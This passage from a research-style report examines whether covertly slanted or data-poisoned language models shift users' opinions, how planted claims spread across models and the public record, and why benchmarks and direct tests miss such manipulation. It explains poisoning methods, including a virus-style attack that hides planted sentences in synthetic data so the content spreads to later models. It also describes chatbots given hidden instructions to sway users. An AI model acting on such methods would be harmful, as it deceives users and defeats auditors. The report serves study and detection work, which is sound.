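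The other task was closer to looking something up. Participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, then asked the chatbot about them. Four out of five first asked simply what the subject was. The slanted chatbots shifted opinions here too, with some exceptions. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people in that direction. Since an answer can influence readers even if nobody has slanted it, it is harder to tell how much influence manipulation adds.

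### Suggested wording

Writing assistants put words into a person's own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

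People who wrote with an assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write sentences supporting the assistant's position. They wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they had not simply accepted its suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant was favourable to social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

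Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The assistants changed what people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations and what they said they believed by about 0.2. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a typical group to ahead of about 58% of it. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only once, minutes after the writing task, so their experiment cannot show whether the change lasted.

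*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two further experiments with 2,582 people on more contentious topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept its suggestions.

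*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, offers an explanation for this. Writers normally search their memories for something to say, but with suggestions on the screen, they spend more of their effort judging and developing the assistant's ideas. Someone may reject every suggested sentence and still think about the subject in the assistant's terms.

### Noticing the slant

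Most people did not notice that the writing assistants were one-sided. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People therefore seem less likely to notice a slant that matches their own views.

Recognising that a chatbot is biased may not protect people much from its influence. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, but their opinions and budget allocations shifted about as much as those of users who didn't. The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In some comparisons, people who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected. This is weak support for AI education, because these people rated their own knowledge and may have differed from the others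 in many other ways.

The evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither step significantly reduced the shift in their views. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, after telling some of them that it was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

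A warning about a political opponent gives readers a particular reason to resist, which a general disclaimer does not. After the strongest warning, participants wrote longer replies and argued more. But ChatGPT was giving them the consensus view among economists, so the warning made them more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Warnings of this kind cannot help readers tell planted claims from honest corrections. Even with the warning, almost three-quarters of the chatbot's influence remained.

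### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, people used a slanted model and were assigned a topic to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search and other common features, which 3,160 registered American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of these voters used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited the chatbot to raising the subject at most once in a conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

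Basic income seldom came up. Participants had agreed to hold at least ten conversations a week, but the average user of the slanted version saw it mentioned in only two or three conversations over the eight weeks. After five weeks, two-thirds had not seen it mentioned at all. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still never encountered the argument.

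The experiment included two other tests with the same participants. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable towards it or balanced. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

| What participants experienced | Shift in standard deviations | New position of a person who started in the middle |
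|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot | 0.034 | Ahead of 51% of people |
| One slanted conversation on a set subject | 0.168 | Ahead of 57% |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | Ahead of 64% |

Velez and colleagues estimate that the open conversation would have changed a hypothetical vote on basic income by 21 percentage points and the covert version by 1 point. The estimate for the covert version is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

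Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the 40% who never saw the argument were unaffected, the average shift among everyone else was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. A company or attacker could make the chatbot argue more forcefully, but people would be more likely to notice. In this experiment, participants noticed the covert slant far less often than the open argument. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, which was so odd that people noticed.

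The result is reassuring about chatbots that have to bring up a subject themselves, but less so when users raise it, for example by asking which car to buy or whether Talvorin is safe with ibuprofen. The social media test is a better guide to those cases. The effect in that test was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

### From instructed models to poisoned ones

A poisoned model would often have a weaker slant than the models in these experiments. Jakesch and colleagues found that 86% of the complete sentences their assistant suggested took the intended side. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in pretraining data, but after post-training, these had shifted their largest model by only 2.6 percentage points.

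Nobody has measured how the effect on people changes with the strength of the slant, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a neutral assistant takes each side half the time and changes nobody's mind. Jakesch and colleagues' favourable assistant then took its side 36 percentage points more often than a neutral one, and 10 points more of its users said that social media is good. If the effect is proportional, an assistant that takes one side 3 points too often would produce a shift of

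10 × 3 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

This is about 8,000 people in every million users. An experiment would need more than 50,000 people in each group to reliably detect a shift that small, so a weak slant could have a real effect that none of these studies could find.

A weakly slanted assistant may also start agreeing with the user. Jakesch and colleagues found that when people argued strongly against the assistant's opinion, its suggestions began to support theirs. The researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction before the latest sentence to keep the assistant supporting the intended opinion. They had also tried fine-tuning, which is closer to poisoning because it changes the model's weights, but the resulting models did not produce the intended opinion consistently. A poisoned model has no hidden instruction to correct it, so its answers might drift towards the user's existing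 opinion.

Attackers who can reach post-training data may be able to slant a model's answers much more effectively. Yan and colleagues made 40% of a model's answers about Joe Biden negative with only 52 planted examples. That slant is strong enough that the experiments with models instructed to give slanted answers are a reasonable guide to how it would affect people's views.

The people in the experiments also differed from ordinary users. Researchers paid them, and many had to complete a minimum number of exchanges. Unlike ordinary users, they could not switch to another chatbot halfway through. Ordinary users may also skim an answer that a paid participant would read. On the other hand, most of the experiments involved a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a person might consult the same assistant for years. Repeated exposure could make up for the fading of the effect, although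 Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks.

Most of these studies also measured opinions on political issues, where people usually already have a view. Someone asking about a new tablet may not have one, so a single answer containing a planted claim could be enough to form their opinion. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about such cases, so their small effects don't set an upper limit on the harm from false facts.

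### If few people change their minds

Sceptics doubt that laboratory results will carry over to public life. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue experts, so their success should be visible by now, and it is not. This is good evidence against very large effects, but weaker evidence against a covert shift of one percentage point, which would be hard to see in any election result.

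Sceptics also argue that people choose information that suits them and ignore the rest. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment did accept more suggestions from an assistant that shared their opinion, and people who dislike a chatbot's politics can use a different one. But people have to notice the slant to avoid it, and most participants in that experiment did not. In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants' budgets also moved towards the chatbot's side when it was the opposite of their own, although they had no choice of chatbot.

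Research on state propaganda gives the sceptics more support. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) ran experiments with about 8,700 Chinese respondents to test the softer style that Chinese state media have increasingly adopted. This style had no significant effect on attitudes or political knowledge, and it did not attract more viewers. However, viewers may discount a message because they recognise it as the government's, and a slanted chatbot answer is not labelled that way.

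Some researchers reply that propaganda can succeed without persuading anyone. JOP Blog's *Propaganda That Sells* describes the view that autocrats use it to intimidate or confuse the public. A covert slant seems unlikely to intimidate people, since they have to know who is behind a threat to fear it, but it could confuse them.

Propaganda may also aim to change what people talk about, as Clemson University researchers Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren argue in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's supposed luxuries, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread on X. Each story contained a distinctive word. For instance, hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelensky until the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on its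 jewellery. By counting posts containing these words, Linvill and Warren estimated that an average story accounted for about 8% of all discussion of Zelensky on X in its first week. Politicians who see this discussion may conclude that the public cares about the subject, even if nobody believes the story.

A count like this includes people who mocked the stories as well as those who believed them. That fits the argument, because both groups kept attention on the subject. But Storm-1516 worked through influencers posting in public, while a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory made people more inclined to believe it but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards.

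A slanted model is more likely to change public discussion through writing assistants. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the effect on what people wrote was more than twice the effect on what they believed. If participants had posted what they wrote, some would have shared arguments they did not believe, and their friends would have taken those arguments as the writer's own opinion.

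## What happens to trust and to the public record when manipulation goes unnoticed?

Someone who posts a chatbot's argument as their own opinion passes it on to people who never used the chatbot. Planted text can spread similarly through products built on the same model, through articles and websites, and through the training data of later models. Experiments suggest that ordinary poisoning rarely passes from one model to the next, although researchers have designed an attack that can. Planted text can also damage trust, because people may believe manipulated answers or doubt sound ones. The harm from misplaced doubt is harder to measure and could be just as serious.

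### One mistake in many places

A few AI models answer a large share of users' questions. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports on a survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 49% used AI chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. If both figures count the same kind of use, about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. Other companies build products on the same few models, so a false claim planted in one model could appear in a chatbot, a pharmacy's help desk and a homework app at the same time.

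Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two chatbots each answer 3% of questions about a drug wrongly. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong about the same question is

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or 0.09%

A patient who compared the two models' answers would then have a 97% chance of catching any error by the first. But if both models had learned the same planted claim, they would give the same wrong answers, and comparing them would not reveal the errors.

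Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. Nobody had planted these errors, but overlapping training data is a plausible cause, and planted text could reach several models in the same way.

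Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less. Models tend to favour governments that control the press when they answer in the languages of those countries, so their judgements of news sources may be least reliable in the places where people most want them.

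Users can still check an answer by opening its sources. Across 27 markets, only 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The gap exists mainly because only 9% of people in these markets used chatbots for news. Among those who did, roughly 44% (4 ÷ 9) said they always or often click through. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to do so to verify something. These figures are self-reported, however, and people may overstate how often they check sources.

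The more people see a blatant error, the sooner somebody is likely to report it, and a company that corrects its model also corrects every product that uses that model. This doesn't help with a slant too weak for any single reader to notice, or with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Copies that look like confirmation

People reasonably trust a claim more when several sources agree on it, but the agreement adds no evidence if they all copied it from the same place. Chatbots can hide the copying because, as Sadeddine and colleagues note, they may cite any page that repeats the original source, or make up a source. If a pharmacy's leaflet, a health blog and a student's essay all repeat the false claim about Talvorin, even a careful reader would find three separate authors who wrote in good faith.

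This can also affect the scholarly record, as the retracted paper that cited the invented disease bixonimania showed. Some planted material also takes a form that people are likely to cite, such as think tank reports. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute in Washington, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The aim was to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

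The column rightly warns that citations are lost once such text becomes part of a model's training data. But it assumes that published text always ends up in training data, although filters discard most of what crawlers collect. The reports came to about half a million words, which is very little compared with everything else written about Israel. They may have more effect through people, if a journalist or a Wikipedia editor cites one as independent research.

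### From one model to the next

Planted claims could also spread without any human copying them. Developers now train many models partly on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether poisoning can spread this way. In their scenario, one developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data. A second developer sends that model a large set of ordinary questions and trains a new model on the answers. The infection rate is the share of those answers that contain the planted content.

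The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which they had planted 2%, or about 80 to 100. Some of the planted examples praised Donald Trump, others gave a wrong value for the mathematical constant *e*, and others recommended OpenAI as the best technology company. Several of the poisoned models nearly always produced the planted content when asked about its subject. But with ordinary poisoning methods, the infection rate never rose above 1.1%, and in most tests it was below 0.5%.

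The planted content failed to spread because the second developer seldom asked about it. In the question sets that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of questions were about a planted subject. An attacker can't solve this problem by planting more text, because the attacker doesn't choose the questions.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. It hides the planted sentence inside answers on unrelated subjects, so that a model trained on them learns to insert it almost anywhere. The attacker looks for common phrases that could continue in many different ways, because an extra sentence fits most easily there. The attacker can also use a language model to write linking text that makes the insertion read more smoothly. The table shows the infection rates.

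| Planted content | Ordinary poisoning | New attack, best insertion points | New attack with linking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for Donald Trump | 0.2% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
| Wrong value for *e* | 0.2% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI as the best technology company | 0.1% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

The planted content made up a far larger share of the generated text than of the original training data. Models trained on the generated text showed the planted behaviour about as often as the first poisoned models did.

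The obvious weakness of this attack outside the laboratory is that users would notice it, because it spreads only if the model keeps inserting the planted content where it doesn't belong. Even with linking text, at least one answer in seven contained it. A chatbot that praised a politician in a seventh of its answers about cooking or algebra would soon make the news, as Grok did when it brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. Automatic checks are less reliable than an alert reader. The researchers' own detector, which looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is, caught 87% of random insertions but only about 30% of disguised ones, and it wrongly flagged 14% of clean samples.

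The experiment also favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker could alter fine-tuning data, which outsiders can seldom do, and the second developer's questions came from the same datasets as the poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that such spread is possible, but not that a comment posted on a website would pass through two generations of commercial models.

The finding that ordinary poisoning hardly spreads has limits too. If a developer generated ten million answers and 0.1% contained a planted claim, the next model would train on 10,000 copies of it. For simple triggered behaviours, the number of copies seems to matter more than their share of the data. The finding also depends on asking the first model general-purpose questions. A developer generating synthetic text about medicine would ask about drug combinations far more often, and so collect more of whatever that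 model had learned about Talvorin.

### Fewer honest pages

The public record could also get worse if fewer people publish accurate text. Sadeddine and colleagues call this risk cannibalization. If chatbots answer every question themselves, websites lose the visitors who bring in advertising, subscriptions and donations, and their owners may stop writing. Future models would then have fewer good sources to learn from. Large publishers can sell their content to AI companies, as News Corp did in a deal with OpenAI worth an estimated $250 million over five years. Small newspapers and individual bloggers don't have that option, although they may be the only ones writing about a town or a rare disease.

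There are early signs that people are changing how they get information. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a survey for the Reuters Institute in which people who use AI for information said they now use search engines and news less, with the larger shift away from search. The survey did not measure whether any site had closed or published less as a result. If sites that rely on visitors do publish less, planted text could become a larger share of what is written on small subjects even if nobody plants more of it, because propagandists don't need visitors to keep publishing.

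### How many people rely on AI, and how far they trust it

Estimates of how many people get information from AI vary because surveys ask different questions. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether people ever use chatbots for a given purpose, while the Reuters Institute asks about use in the past week. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that asked about AI in general.

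| Source | People surveyed | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | 48 markets | Chatbots for news, past week | 10% |
| Simon | Six countries | AI for news | 9% |
| Simon | Same survey | AI for getting information, past week | 38% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Chatbots for news, ever | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Chatbots for medical advice, ever | 20% |
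| Ponsford | UK | AI to access news | About 20% |

News is a minor use in most of these surveys. Pew found that more Americans went to chatbots for medical advice than for news, and a planted claim can do more direct harm in medical advice. Use for information is also growing fast. Simon's figure rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and then to 38%. The trend for news is less clear. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports a rise in the US since 2025, but the Reuters Institute found no rise in the US or the UK, according to Press Gazette.

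Many people see AI answers in search results without asking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who distrusts chatbots and never opens one can still read a planted claim at the top of a results page.

Only 20% of people in the Reuters Institute survey trust news from chatbots, though 44% of chatbot users do, compared with 17% of everyone else. Trust in news overall is also low, at 37%, which the University of Oxford describes as the lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Simon reports much higher trust among people who use AI for a particular purpose. Of those who used it for news, 72% trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who asked factual questions and 76% of those who wanted advice.

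Many of these people may use AI for convenience rather than because they trust it. In Simon's survey, 64% said they use it because it is faster and easier, and only 21% because it is more reliable than other sources. Many also know that it makes mistakes. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of them found it easy to tell what was true.

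Their caution has some basis. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to a summary of the same name by the German broadcaster DW, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC test earlier that year, and companies have since replaced many of their models. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience.

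This study measured accuracy, not content integrity. Missing sources and outdated facts are mostly ordinary failures, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone planted them. But frequent unintentional errors make manipulation harder to notice. If a fifth of answers already contain a major error, a few more errors on one subject will not stand out.

Surveys of trust can't show whether the answers people trusted were true. They also can't measure unnoticed manipulation, because people who don't know they were deceived can't report it. The link between using chatbots and trusting them could run in either direction. Someone who says they trust chatbots in general may still ask a pharmacist before combining two drugs.

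### Doubt as an excuse

Once people know that manipulation is possible, anyone can use it as an excuse to dismiss a true claim. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that the maker of Talvorin hid evidence of kidney damage, and chatbots repeat the story. The company can reply that its rivals poisoned the chatbots' training data. Nobody can quickly prove otherwise, because a model has no record of which pages a claim came from. An answer found through search is easier to defend, because the chatbot can link to the newspaper's report.

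The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence as fake the liar's dividend. They were concerned with fake videos, but written reports may be more vulnerable to such denials. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno described real political scandals to American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed the reports as misinformation gained support when the evidence was text, but the same claim had little effect when it was video. These were survey experiments about news reports, so they don't show how people would react to a claim that a chatbot had been poisoned. But chatbot answers are also text, and readers have even less ability to check how they were produced.

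An attacker can gain even from a campaign that fails. If people conclude that they cannot believe anything a chatbot writes, they will doubt accurate answers about the attacker's claim as well as the claim itself.

Use of AI for information has more than tripled in two years, even as newspapers have covered Russian propaganda in chatbots, an invented hot-dog champion and a president's supposed death from rabies. So far, this does not support the argument by Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, that a few news stories about a model promoting fraud or dangerous medical advice could undermine trust beyond repair. Since most people use AI for its speed, they may keep using it while believing it less. However, none of those stories involved an actual death that became well known, and one that did might have a stronger effect.

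### When warnings do harm

Warnings about manipulation can mislead people about how common it is. Before the 2024 elections, many politicians and commentators predicted a flood of AI-made falsehoods. In December 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low number, and the figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers missed, as well as private conversations with chatbots. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the predictions. Chatbots also played a modest part in the 2026 American elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of adults used them to get information about the elections.

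Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots NPR and NewsGuard tested rejected most false premises and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia uncritically. A user who went back to ordinary search out of fear might therefore see more propaganda. However, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and these summaries are the form of AI that people most often encounter without choosing to.

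Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, points out that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to a conspiracy theory. These failures would not show up in a count of debunked claims.

Distrust can also harm people when the answers are sound. About three-quarters of Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that distrust of their accuracy was a reason, and 45% called it a major one. Some of them are probably right to stay away. But a person with no doctor nearby who ignores a correct warning about Talvorin and ibuprofen could suffer the same kidney damage as someone who believes a planted claim. General alarm makes people more likely to ignore correct answers. A warning that names the subject, the product and the false claim lets people check that claim without distrusting everything else.

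### Who bears most of the harm

Speakers of languages with little online text have the least protection. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text can more easily saturate the web in such a language. Speakers also have fewer other pages to compare an answer with, and probably fewer journalists and fact-checkers to expose a false one, so a mistake that would last a day in English could last for years.

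More people in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in Southern and Eastern Europe, may soon depend on chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute found that growth in this use came largely from these regions. A third of those who use chatbots for news do so partly to have it translated into their preferred language. They may be unable to read the original, which would make it hard to catch a slant the model adds in translation.

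Developers building models for smaller languages may rely on open training sets, whose makers publish their sources and filtering tools. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could study these to write text that passes the filters, although nobody has measured how much this would help. Keeping the tools secret would make such attacks harder, but it would also stop outside researchers from searching the data for planted text.

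In the Reuters Institute survey, 17% of the youngest adults used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. But the heaviest users also follow the news closely and have other sources that might contradict a planted claim. The danger is greater for someone who asks a single question about a medicine or a local official, in a language with few other pages on the subject, and has no reason to ask again.

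## Can anyone tell that a model has been manipulated?

A person who asks a chatbot a single question about a medicine has almost no way to tell whether someone planted the answer. Professional testers can do better, but no method finds every kind of manipulation. General benchmarks rarely reveal manipulation. Direct questions can reveal a planted claim if the tester knows what to ask, but they don't reliably show what the model does with that claim. The more powerful methods require the model's weights or training data, which often only the developer has.

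### Why general benchmarks miss it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model with 9 billion weights on 1,800 documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. Afterwards, the model favoured the false location in all 12 of the researchers' own tests. But only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, so getting every one of them wrong would have lowered its score by

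6 ÷ 14,042 ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points

The model answered all six questions correctly, including two about the location of the spleen. Its overall score fell from 77.4% to 69.3%, but a copy trained on matching documents that gave the true location also fell, to 69.6%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the false content. A tester without the second copy could not have known what caused the drop.

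Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 manipulated models for *ToxScreen* and found a similar pattern. On average, the models' scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean copies. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, where scores moved by up to 10%. The researchers suggest watching this benchmark for signs of tampering. However, the score fell in models that had learned to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models with a planted negative slant, so a tester would need to know the model's normal score.

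### A game that tests what a model does with a fact

The term "audit gap" comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who measured the gap with a game called Guess the Capital. It works like this:

1. The researchers train two copies of a model on the same text about countries and their capitals. For some countries, one copy reads 1,000 extra true statements and the other reads 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The text contains no trigger and nothing about the game.
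2. Software lays out eight city cards: the true capital, the false capital and six others. The model does not see them.
3. The software asks the model seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the country's capital is one of four named cities.
4. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the seven answers. Any two cards differ on four of the questions, so one wrong answer cannot change the pick.

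The same rule applies to both copies, so any difference between their cards must come from their answers. The researchers also tested each model directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to the true and false capitals after phrases such as "The capital of France is". The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Model (weights) | False capital preferred in direct tests | False card picked: true training → false training | Correct card picked: true training → false training |
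|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
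| Kimi Linear (48 billion) | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

All eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, yet the rule picked the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true data. The rule's tolerance of errors explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean copies. This model had learned the false statement but did not apply it consistently when the question took another form.

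Correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In seven of the eight models, they fell by more than false picks rose, so the rule must also have picked other wrong cities more often. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match can be a third city. A planted claim can therefore cause a wrong decision that seems unrelated to it. In Gemma, where correct picks fell the most, some of the damage may be more general. In a separate run with fewer false statements, Gemma also got worse at questions whose answers were the same for both capitals.

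### Passing the question but failing the task

A model can also pass a test on a fact and still act on the false version. When Tian and Rizoiu used 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a tester would have passed those facts. But those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the true card to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the larger model. Between two clean copies, such switches happened on only about three boards for the smaller model and one or two for the larger.

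A pass-or-fail test hides how close the result was. For the facts that passed, the clean copy of the smaller model favoured the true capital by a factor of roughly 100 million per token. After false training, the factor was only about 1.2, so a differently worded question could produce a wrong answer.

The order of a task can also affect whether the error appears. One poisoned model correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 questions about a currency or continent, the poisoned models with 1.5 billion weights gave the answer that matched the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they did not. Few of these questions passed the researchers' strict checks, so the result shows that such errors happen but doesn't show how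 common they are.

### Correcting the fact

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair poisoned models. Further training on text that left out the countries concerned did not help, and answers beginning with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced all the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. Yet the game's rule picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance (12.5%). With clean models given the same extra training, it picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

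Before the correction, the same poisoned models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game. Training them on the truth therefore damaged decisions that had been mostly sound. The corrected models answered yes to about half of the questions, whether or not yes was right, and the experiment does not show why.

In a second experiment, the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as planted text on the web usually would. Correction again restored the direct answers, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The collapse in the first experiment may therefore be unusual, but it is a good reason to retest models on whole tasks after any repair.

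### The story without the number

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether real misinformation behaves the same way, using Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires.

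The researchers trained three copies of a small model on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. They gave each copy 12 prompts, such as a request for a short news brief. Copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after corrected text and one after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson.

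Only seven of those 15 answers gave 183, the number in the posts. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a tester who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described arrests for arson but gave the correct number, 24, led to false arrest claims in seven of 12 answers, while passages that gave the inflated number but described the charges accurately led to none.

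Decisions based on the model's answer did not improve as the false figure of 183 became less frequent. The researchers asked for the number of people charged and checked each reply against two limits, 50 and 100. The true count exceeds neither. As training went on, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but most of them changed to 133, also above both limits. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The model was bad at this task in any case, with 68 wrong outcomes after neutral text and 48 after corrected text.

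### What the gap means for testers

Testers who question a model should also give it the tasks that people will use it for. For Talvorin, that means requesting pain-relief plans and patient leaflets as well as asking whether the tablet is safe with ibuprofen. Testers should read what the model writes rather than rely on the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, which can mislead. In one test, Llama wrote a false capital 17 times, and in ten of those cases it had given the true capital the higher probability. Testers should also look for the false claim itself, not only for the exact figures or phrases planted in the training data.

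The percentages do not apply to commercial chatbots. In the tests of the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens at the higher dose, compared with at most 0.1% in the pretraining experiments on brand preferences. The largest model has 48 billion weights but uses only 3 billion of them at a time. The bushfire and main correction results each come from one small model and three runs. One run produced only two false arrest claims, while another produced eight. When the researchers tried the correction on other models, clean copies also lost the ability to play the game, so the researchers could learn nothing about poisoning from those tests.

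Larger models may also apply what they have learned more consistently, as the one Slocum and colleagues trained on false facts seemed to. The answer to a direct question might then predict a model's decisions better. But even a few clear exceptions show that a correct answer does not prove a model has not been manipulated.

### Asking and comparing

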